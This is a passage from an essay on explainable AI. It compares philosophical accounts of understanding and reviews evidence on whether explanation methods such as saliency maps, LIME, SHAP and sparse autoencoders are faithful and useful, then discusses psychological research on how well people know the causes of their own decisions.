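A scientist might use a network in a similar way, running it on altered inputs to answer questions about what would have happened. Beisbart doubts that this gives the scientist understanding, because only the scientist and the computer together can answer the questions, and that pair is a different subject from the scientist. This is a good objection if the question is whether people understand, but it has less force for someone who would be satisfied if the pair did.

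### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding is a kind of compression. Roughly, an agent understands something to the extent that it has a compact representation from which it can produce a lot of accurate and useful information. If ratings of flats come in steps of 0.1, each of the six ratings has 11 possible values, so there are 1,771,561 possible pairs of flats. Someone who knows the three weights and the rule "take the higher total" can work out the system's choice for every pair from one line, and so understands the system better than someone who has only a list of those choices.

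This fits the intuition about the copied network, which is no more compact than the original. A machine could meet the condition, perhaps with a representation that no person could read, although what counts as useful still depends on somebody's purposes. But a compact representation need not match the steps a system takes. The three weights and the rule generate the choices of both P and Q, even though P never computes a total. Speith and colleagues have a practical reservation about accounts that focus on mental processes, including an earlier one by Wilkenfeld, because researchers can't readily measure those processes.

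| Account | Who or what could qualify | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation as the causes themselves | Nobody has to understand | Did these causes produce the output? |
| Explanation as communication | Any audience that can understand | Does the audience understand better afterwards? |
| Grasping a true explanation | Any agent that can accept an explanation | Is it correct, and can the agent apply it to similar cases? |
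| Useful falsehoods | Any agent that benefits from simplification | Does the simplification hold where the agent relies on it? |
| Ability | Any agent that performs well enough | Can the agent predict, intervene, explain or design? |
| Compression | Any agent with a compact representation | How much accurate, useful information can the agent get from it? |

None of these accounts limits understanding to humans, so the best reason to put people first is practical. Buyers, patients and applicants have to act on what they learn.

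### Humphreys's anthropocentric predicament

Humphreys, who supplied the usual definition of opacity, thinks that science has already moved beyond what people can understand unaided. He coined the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how people can understand and evaluate computational methods that "transcend our own abilities" (quoted in Buijsman and Durán, 2024, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*). Instruments took over some of the work of the senses long ago. Humphreys argues that a theory of scientific knowledge can no longer be built around human abilities, because computers are now taking over representation and calculation as well.

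In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) traces how Humphreys extended this argument to neural networks. People choose a network's general structure, but the network forms its own internal representations during training. As long as scientists can translate these representations into the terms of their own field, they can judge the network by their own standards. If the network is opaque, the translation may fail, and then scientists are no longer central to the process.

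Ratti thinks Humphreys exaggerates the loss, because opacity matters for some goals and not for others. Cancer researchers who want to explain a tumour's mechanism can't match the relations inside a large network to relations between biological parts and processes. But if they want to sort tumours into types, they can check the network's classes against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the network produced those classes.

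Scientists also control much of what surrounds the network. They choose the data and decide what would make the data representative. They also decide how to measure success, which is less straightforward than it sounds. For a program that detects tumours, *precision* is the share of its positive results that are correct, and *recall* is the share of actual tumours that it finds. A common measure, which Ratti discusses, combines the two:

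F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Suppose one program has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and a second has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. If β is 1, both score 0.72. If β is 2, which gives recall more weight, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.82. Scientists have to set β themselves, by deciding how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to raise a false alarm.

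But Ratti concedes to Humphreys that biologists who use networks may come to prioritise prediction and classification, because networks are better suited to these than to explaining mechanisms. The biologists would still hold the network to their own standards, but using it would have influenced which standards they chose.

Ratti makes a good case that people still direct this kind of science. However, people can direct a method without understanding its results, and the predicament remains for researchers who want mechanisms. One response is to settle for justified belief. Buijsman and Durán describe a view that scientists may believe a computer model's results if the model is reliable, based on evidence such as validation, past successes and expert knowledge. Scientists could then rely on an opaque network, but they would not understand why its predictions are true.

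### Understanding the world through a model

People might also understand the world by using a model that they don't understand. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that opacity is not the main obstacle to this. The economist Thomas Schelling built a simple model of segregation using two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated.

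A person can learn from this model without knowing how a programmer wrote a computer version of it. But without evidence that real people move house for the reasons it assumes, the model explains only how segregation could arise, not why it did in any actual city. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world *link uncertainty*.

Sullivan applies the idea to Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people, which predicts illnesses including schizophrenia. The network shows that such predictions can be made from records alone, but not why a particular marker goes with a disease. Sullivan thinks explaining that link mainly requires more evidence about the disease, not more detail about the network's weights. Opacity still matters in extreme cases. People who knew only a model's inputs and outputs would learn little from it, and developers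 need to know enough to notice when a network is using the snow in the background to distinguish wolves from dogs.

Beisbart is more sceptical about what scientists can learn just by training a network and running it. One example is a set of networks that forecast the weather only slightly worse than a leading physical model, although their developers used almost no knowledge of meteorology. Such a forecast amounts to an argument that starts from the earlier conditions, uses the network's function to describe how the weather changes, and concludes what the weather will be later. The middle step contains no law or cause that anyone can recognise. In a conventional simulation, that step contains the equations of fluid flow, which also explain many other things.

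The network may still contain an explanation, but scientists can't accept it or reason from it if they don't know what it is. In one case, researchers did recover Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the orbits of planets. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out" because they had already built Newton's second and third laws into the network.

The two views are closer than they look. Beisbart allows that a network can supply useful information to a wider investigation, which is mostly what the optimists have in mind, and both sides deny that accuracy is enough. Buijsman and Durán describe a case that supports this caution. A network trained to replace part of a climate model predicted very accurately, but failed once sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 degrees. One philosopher thinks it failed because it had learned correlations without representing the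 physical processes behind them.

Sullivan's argument helps a doctor who wants to know why people fall ill, because evidence about the disease can make up for some ignorance of the network. It does not help CK, the customer who was refused a phone contract, because evidence about why people fail to pay their phone bills would not have explained why the firm's system turned her down.

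## Do explanations that satisfy people describe the model correctly?

CK had no way to check whether the firm's account of its scoring system was true. People who get explanations from software such as LIME are usually in the same position, even when nobody wants to mislead them. This would matter little if convincing explanations were nearly always correct. To find out whether they are, researchers have tried explanation methods on models they had deliberately damaged or whose workings they already knew. They have also tested what people can do with the explanations.

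### Saliency maps of damaged networks

A saliency map, which is a feature attribution for an image, colours each pixel according to how much it supposedly contributed to the network's answer. If a network labels a photograph "bird", a map that highlights the bird can look right without describing the network correctly, because a method that simply traced outlines would also highlight the bird, whatever the network was doing.

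Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. If they do, the maps should change when the learned weights are removed. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and drew a new map at each stage. The maps from one method, guided backpropagation, stayed the same even when every weight was random.

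Another test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. It got over 95% of these images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. An edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a network, produced very similar maps.

Other methods did better. The simplest one measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, and its maps changed, as they should, when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, gave a mixed result. The shape of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, stopped matching those in the original map almost at once. The shape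 survives partly because the method multiplies a measure of sensitivity by the pixel's own value. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels have a value of zero, so they score zero whatever the network's weights are, and the digit stands out.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that a method can fail a sanity check on one task and pass on another. Guided backpropagation had failed earlier, but this paper used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

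Passing the test is also weak evidence, because a method that drew random dots for each new network would pass. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, and reports that its maps changed greatly when the weights were random. The paper takes this as a sign that the maps show what the model responds to in an image, but the test only shows that they depend on the model in some way.

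### Methods that disagree

When two methods explain the same decision differently, at least one of them may seem wrong. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They asked data scientists what they count as disagreement and turned the answers into scores, such as the share of top features whose rank, sign, or both match across the two explanations.

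For flat B's total of 60, LIME gives weights of 50 for size, 30 for light and 20 for quiet. Shapley values, with flat A as the starting point, give −15 for size, +18 for light and −2 for quiet. Only quiet has the same rank in both lists, and only light has the same sign. The two explanations therefore have no agreement on the strictest of these scores, which requires an attribute to match on both rank and sign. Both explanations are still correct, because LIME's weights measure how quickly the total changes with each rating, while the Shapley values divide B's one-point lead over A among the three attributes.

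Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but integrated gradients and another pixel-based method showed almost no agreement (0.001).

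*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most reported disagreements, like the one about flat B, arise because the methods compute different quantities and so should be expected to differ. On this view, a method is unreliable only if its ranking of the features changes between runs with the same settings. The paper also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so better software will not eliminate the disagreements.

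This is a good defence of the methods, but it doesn't help someone who receives one list of numbers and doesn't know which question it answers. Even specialists have trouble. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had met disagreements between explanations at work. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* concludes that developers should instead build networks that are interpretable from the start.

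### Trust in wrong answers

An explanation can make people more willing to follow a model whether or not the explanation is correct. By 2020, researchers had run a number of experiments in which people made decisions with a model's advice. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020), in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, knew of none in which explanations had significantly improved people's accuracy, except where people had come to trust a model that was more accurate than they were. Suppose someone working alone is right 60% of the time and the model is right 80% of the time. Anything that makes her copy the model more often will improve her accuracy, even if she understands nothing about the model.

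The same habit does harm when the model is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Those who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was incorrect.

Explanations may also help people catch one kind of error while making them miss more of another. Lai and colleagues describe a study of toxic online comments in which explanations led to fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The study's researchers suspected that people find it easier to see that a highlighted phrase is harmless than to find a toxic phrase the model has overlooked.

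Later results are more mixed. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites many studies in which people decided better with explanations, but finds that the effects vary and sometimes run counter to people's actual performance. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), Chen and Talwalkar report that explanations did not help with detecting fraud or matching papers to reviewers. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, warns against assuming that explanations always increase trust.

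Many evaluations only record what people say about the explanations. In an experiment from November 2026, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a language model wrote explanations to accompany the output of explanation software. People's ratings of their own understanding and trust rose. Nearly all the increase in trust (0.239 of 0.255 points) was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. This suggests that people trusted the system more because they felt they understood it, but the ratings don't measure whether they actually did.

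*MetaExplainer* (2025) presents a system that produces several types of explanation, and reports that over 90% of its 20 participants responded positively on trust and curiosity. The table behind this percentage seems to count neutral answers as satisfied.

### How few systems face a test with people

Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, reviewed 34 explanation systems, mostly from 2019 to 2021. They placed each on a seven-level scale according to how much it helps users work out for themselves how the AI behaves:

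1. The features the AI looked at
2. Examples it got right
3. Examples it got wrong
4. The rules it follows
5. The reasons for its failures
6. A way to explore what would change its answer
7. A two-way exchange in which user and system both adapt

Eleven systems, about a third of the total, reached level 6 or 7, and Hoffman and colleagues concluded that progress was being made. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites the same review as showing that most systems give shallow and inadequate explanations. Both readings fit the scores, but the scores are somewhat unreliable. Two raters initially agreed only about half the time, and the team reached full agreement by discussing cases and revising the definitions.

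The scale also doesn't measure correctness, so a system that let users explore false counterfactuals could reach level 6. More worryingly, only 11 of the 165 reports Hoffman and colleagues started with described experiments with human participants and their results. The 165 included reviews and opinion pieces, so the share among papers that built something was probably higher, but it would still have been low for a field whose purpose is to help people understand.

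Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that explaining an opaque model afterwards is paradoxical. If an explanation matched the model completely, the model would no longer be opaque, so any explanation of an opaque model must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts verify a system's outputs, and keep model-centred methods for technical analysis. The argument works only if a faithful explanation has to be complete, but the one-line description of program Q is faithful without being complete.

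### Correct explanations that people can't use

Even an explanation known to be correct may not help. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled exactly how correct the explanations were in an experiment with 200 people. They showed participants a series of jagged curves, which an AI supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve contained a stretch with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B), hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A coloured highlight showed which part of the curve the AI had supposedly used, but not whether it had detected a peak or a valley there.

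Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves and learned after each one whether they were right. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. Each person belonged to one of four groups, which differed in how much of the highlight covered the stretch that mattered.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy on the last 20 curves | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
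| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give a score of 50%, so the two groups with the least accurate highlights had learned almost nothing. The difference between the groups with 85% and 100% correct highlights was too uncertain to interpret. Correct highlights clearly helped, but only 23 of the 51 people with perfect highlights got at least 16 of the last 20 curves right, and many of the others were close to guessing. Some participants seemed not to think beyond the highlights, and wrote that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

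People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect highlights. Within groups, people's ratings of the explanations were somewhat related to their own accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. People therefore couldn't rely on feeling confused to recognise a misleading explanation.

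The experiment was limited because it used a simple rule and no real AI. Every group also saw highlights, so it doesn't show how much a correct highlight helps compared with none. But its results fit earlier ones that Baer and colleagues describe. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between the measured correctness of saliency maps and how well people could use them to predict a model's behaviour. Kares and colleagues compared three saliency methods by people's ratings, people's performance and computed faithfulness, and found that the best method depended on the kind of measure used.

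The highlights in this experiment were at least easy to read, but explanations that include more of the model are harder to follow. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a complete and correct account of a complex system would be as complex as the system, so it would probably help mainly developers. They found that many systems relied on graphs, feature trees and colour-coded tables that were cryptic to everyone except their designers.

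Expertise doesn't always help people use explanations well. Krishna and colleagues describe a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists understood the leading interpretability methods poorly and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. They also describe work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people using models that are supposed to be interpretable without added explanation sometimes became worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes. When a model is simple enough to show in full, faithfulness is not in doubt, so the problem must lie in what people do with the information.

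### Interpretability tools against simpler methods

Specialists who study a model's activations can also test whether their tools do a practical job better than simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on two small language models from Google, using 500 concepts. One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept, and the other was to steer the model to include the concept in its answers.

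Sparse autoencoders were the main interpretability tool tested. Each concept was the label of an autoencoder feature, so one might expect that feature to detect the concept well. The other methods included probes, counts of the words in the text, prompting (asking a language model in plain words), and difference in means, which averages the activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it.

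The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For steering, a language model marked each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept (c), on following the instruction (i) and on fluency (f), and the overall score was

3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is low if any one of the three is low. An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero counts as zero.

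| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word count | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |

Wu and colleagues found that counting words detected a concept far better than the autoencoder feature labelled with that concept. The comparison favours word counts a little, because a language model wrote the test texts and probably repeated certain wording that a word count could pick up. But when Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used examples to find the best feature for each concept, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoder often had a feature close to the concept, but the label was attached to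 a different one. Programs had generated the labels, and Wu and colleagues think this partly explains the poor result.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up this possibility by looking for autoencoder features that were active in posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. When these tags were used as labels for the features, steering with the features came close to the benchmark's published score for LoRA, a way of training a model further with relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder features, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

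Few methods steer a model better than prompting, because developers train models to follow instructions. But prompting a model to write about baseball does not show how it represents baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen think steering is more valuable as a way to check a feature's label. If strengthening the "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right. This is a reasonable defence of steering, but in making it they accept that a label can sound right and be wrong. The labels are the part of the explanation that people read, so even a faithful method can leave them with a false account.

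### What each standard can take from the evidence

If a lender surveys its customers and finds that they are happy with its explanations, a regulator still has no reason to think the explanations are true. An explanation can seem plausible, even to experts, without being faithful to the model's computation. A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful either. Even if the lender could prove that its explanation matched the computation exactly, it would still have to find out whether an applicant could use it to contest the decision.

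Supporters of the human-centred standard can fairly reply that they ask for understanding rather than satisfaction, and that a proper test of understanding measures what people can do. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) uses such a test. Participants forecast bicycle demand with the help of a model that makes systematic errors because it was trained on only part of the data. The experiment measures how accurate their forecasts are, how well they know which factors the model responds to, and whether they can say where it goes wrong. The correct answers come from the model's behaviour and from comparing it with a model trained on all the data, so general knowledge about cycling is not enough, and an explanation that merely sounds sensible should be little help.

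This reply answers the objection that the human-centred standard rewards pleasant stories. It also makes the two standards more alike, because an explanation can hardly pass such a test unless it is partly right about how the model behaves.

Predicting an AI's behaviour well doesn't prove that a person understands the rule it follows. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 23 people predicted the AI well from perfect highlights, but nine of them described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Some of the nine may have understood the pattern but struggled to put it into words, and their predictions alone could not settle this. Tests of performance on ordinary cases also can't distinguish between different programs that perform the same on those cases.

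Another limit of testing whether people can spot errors is that someone must already know what the errors are. The researchers in the bicycle study knew where their model was weak because they had a better one to compare it with. A bank that doesn't know how its credit model fails can't give its staff the same test, and would need another way to look for the fault.

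## How well people know the causes of their own decisions

A loan officer who gives a sincere reason for refusing someone may still be wrong about why she refused. The double standard argument relies on evidence that such mistakes are common. A *self-report*, someone's account of the causes of their own behaviour, is hard to check because researchers have to find the real cause in some other way. They usually change something in a situation, see whether people's choices change, and then ask them why they chose as they did.

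### Stockings and detergent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case that people have little or no access to the processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

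In another experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then took a word association test. Some pairs were meant to make a particular answer more likely, as "ocean-moon" was for "Tide" when students were asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, memorising the pairs doubled the average share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

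When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly whether the word pairs might have had an effect, about a third of the students said yes. To check whether these students had noticed an actual influence, they compared the number who reported one with the number the pair had probably influenced. Suppose 20 out of 100 students who learned a pair say "Tide", and 10 out of 100 who didn't learn it do. The pair probably influenced about 10 students, so if 5 report an influence, the ratio is 50%. The actual ratios ranged from 0% to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more people reported one than the pair had probably influenced.

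Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer questions about the causes of their decisions by inferring a plausible cause, without remembering how they decided. If so, an outsider should identify the causes just as accurately. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file that varied in five ways, such as whether she had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They judged the applicant and said how each detail had affected their judgements. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgements.

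When the women judged the applicant's intelligence, their reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses did slightly better, at 0.98. When the women judged how much they liked the applicant, the correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. On this view, *introspection* is access to one's own states or processes that an outside observer of one's behaviour doesn't have, so even an accurate report is no evidence of it unless people know more about themselves than observers do.

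Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their experiments. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect. Shoppers might have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking silly. A student who mentioned his mother's detergent may have been partly right, since a word pair could contribute to an answer without being its main cause.

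*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) repeats a more damaging objection to the stocking experiment. Shoppers tended to examine the pairs one at a time from left to right. If they followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this one", they would have chosen the pair on the far right, because the stockings were identical. They would then have been correct to say that they chose by quality, because position affected only the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who sees one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

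This explains the preference for the right-hand pair, but not why shoppers said their pair was better when all the pairs were identical. A philosopher replying to Newell and Shanks suggests that the experiment encouraged *confabulation*, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons, made up after the fact. Any feature a shopper mentioned would be a wrong answer. Judging introspection by such a case is like judging colour vision in dim light. The philosopher thinks introspection may be reliable when people do have reasons, but that this would be hard to test, because the researcher would have to know what those reasons were.

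*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tested whether people know what caused their decision process, when introspection is only supposed to reveal the process. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant who wants to know the cause. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree with Newell and Shanks that the strength of the evidence for unconscious influences depends on how well awareness was measured, but they think the review understates that evidence. The detergent experiment, at least, is harder to explain away than the stocking experiment, because the word pairs changed people's answers without most of them realising it.

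### Reasons for choices people didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) devised a way to detect when people give false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected.

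People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Even when Johansson and colleagues counted everything people said afterwards, the figure was no more than 26%. People were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar trick that worked on shoppers who had tasted jams and smelled teas. They noticed no more than half of the swaps, even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

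People who had missed a swap still explained their choice. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. These reasons can't have produced the original choice. Others described the face they had chosen, for example by saying they liked her smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Independent raters found that the explanations after a swap were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for ordinary choices. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a swap.

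Johansson and colleagues admit that a stricter test would probably have found more detections, and that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them. They wanted to imitate everyday choices, in which people have no reason to be on guard. A more serious limitation is that the experiment can identify false reasons only after a swap. The similarity between the two sets of explanations suggests that people may also make up reasons for their ordinary choices, but doesn't prove it. Someone who is handed a photograph and asked why she chose it may have forgotten which face she chose and simply describe what she likes about the one in her hand. That wouldn't show that she never knew the reason for her original choice.

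Confabulation can be even more striking in patients whose surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In these patients, the right half receives what appears on the left of the visual field and controls the left hand, while usually only the left half can produce speech. *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, describes the best-known experiment. He and Joseph LeDoux showed a snowstorm to the right half of a patient's brain and a bird's foot to the left half. The patient's left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel and the right hand to a chicken. When asked about the shovel, the patient said it was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

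Gazzaniga thinks that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that always looks for explanations, in healthy people as well. One piece of evidence is a game in which people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order. People look for a pattern and are right 68% of the time, the score they would get by guessing "top" in a random 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they always guessed "top", they would be right 80% of the time. The game shows that people see order where there is none, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about their own reasons.

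The surgery also makes these patients a poor guide to everyone else. The part of the brain that produced the answer had no information about the snow, so it could not give the real reason. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, hold that both hemispheres can introspect, which suggests that the patient lacked the relevant information rather than the ability to introspect. Gazzaniga warns that his first three patients turned out to be unusual, and that it can be dangerous to generalise even from one person to another. Some researchers dispute the standard account. According to Discover, Pinto and colleagues tested two patients and concluded that their perception was divided but their consciousness was not. If that is right, it is less clear why such a patient couldn't give the real reason.

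### A hundred choices between homes

There was still no experiment in which researchers could identify people's reasons. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) came close in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, which reports five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of the studies, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described the options by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, or plot and dialogue for films. The homes were imaginary, but the films were real, and people had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they made their choices, but did not say that they would have to report it.

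Afterwards, people said how much each attribute had mattered to them. To check these reports, Morris and colleagues estimated the weights from the choices. In the standard model, the value V of an option is a weighted sum of its ratings, like the flat totals. The probability of choosing option A over option B is then

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where β measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. For example, if β is 10 and A is ahead by 0.3, the person will choose A about 95% of the time, but if A is ahead by only 0.01, the choice is nearly a coin toss. One choice is therefore weak evidence about someone's weights. With 100 choices, a program can search for the weights that best account for all of them.

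Many people don't weigh every factor, so Morris and colleagues also tested for three shortcuts. Flats A and B show how much these shortcuts can matter. With the full weighted sum, B scores 60 and A scores 59.

- *Using a single attribute*: a buyer who looks only at size picks A, the larger flat.
- *Giving equal weight to every attribute she considers*: the ratings add up to 1.6 for A (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.5) and 1.8 for B (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4), so she picks B.
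- *Noting only which flat is ahead on each attribute*: A gets the full 50 points for size and 20 for quiet, B gets the full 30 for light, and she picks A.

Some of the shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible methods, including the full weighted sum. Only 40% of people used the full sum, but earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they probably underestimated how well people know their own choices.

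| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average gap between reported and fitted weights (scale from −1 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Reported the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

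The third row matters because someone who used only one attribute could get a perfect correlation by naming it. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, but the correlations were nearly as high without them. When Morris and colleagues included only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the average correlations were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42, so people did not score well only because they knew which attributes they had ignored.

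People were less accurate about their method. More than half misidentified which of the six they had used, although they were right two to three times as often as they would have been by guessing (about 17%). People who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't.

### What the observers missed

Morris and colleagues then applied the test Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. In two further studies, they paired each of 421 observers with someone from the earlier studies. The observer watched all 100 of that person's choices and then reported the weights and method the person had used. Observers earned more money for more accurate reports, while the people who made the choices had no such incentive.

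The observers still did worse. Their average correlation with the fitted weights was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was lower by 0.17 and 0.25. They were also less likely to identify the right method. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about their own mental processes than observers do. Newell and Shanks had already cited several studies in which people explained their own judgements better than observers could.

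The advantage might come from something other than introspection. A person may remember turning down small homes in the past, or know that she hates traffic. Morris and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out, but think it is unlikely to be the full explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were similar to the other person in age, race and so on. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested asking people for their weights before they make any choices. If those answers were just as accurate, people might only be reporting what they generally care about. Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards, so although people do know their weights, it is reasonable to doubt whether they know them through introspection.

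The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation for the weights. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80, the highest answer given. Senior faculty were the furthest off, at 0.32. Yet the experts were almost exactly right in predicting that 36% of people would report the right method.

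Individuals ranged in accuracy from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Nothing the researchers measured, including reasoning ability and how much insight people thought they had into themselves, explained much of this variation. A loan officer who feels sure of her reasons may therefore be no more accurate about them than a colleague who doesn't.

### Weighing what one has noticed

The pessimistic and optimistic findings can all be true, because they concern different processes. Morris and colleagues labelled every attribute in a table, and people compared the attributes deliberately. Nisbett and Wilson studied influences that people hadn't noticed or wouldn't have thought relevant. Their theory predicts accurate reports when the real causes are plausible and easy to notice, but it doesn't predict that people will be more accurate than observers who have seen the same choices.

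People can also solve a problem without noticing what helped them. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a different hint that Maier knew was useless, and all of them credited that one instead.

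Perception is difficult to report for a similar reason. People can say that they prefer one face to another, but they have no table of attributes to consult. Most real decisions combine perception with deliberate weighing. Suppose a buyer visits flat B on an unusually sunny day and rates its light at 0.9, instead of the 0.8 she would have given on a normal day. With the lower rating, she would have chosen flat A. She could report her weights exactly and still not know that the weather changed her choice. The experiments by Morris and colleagues couldn't detect such a mistake, because participants were given the ratings in a table.

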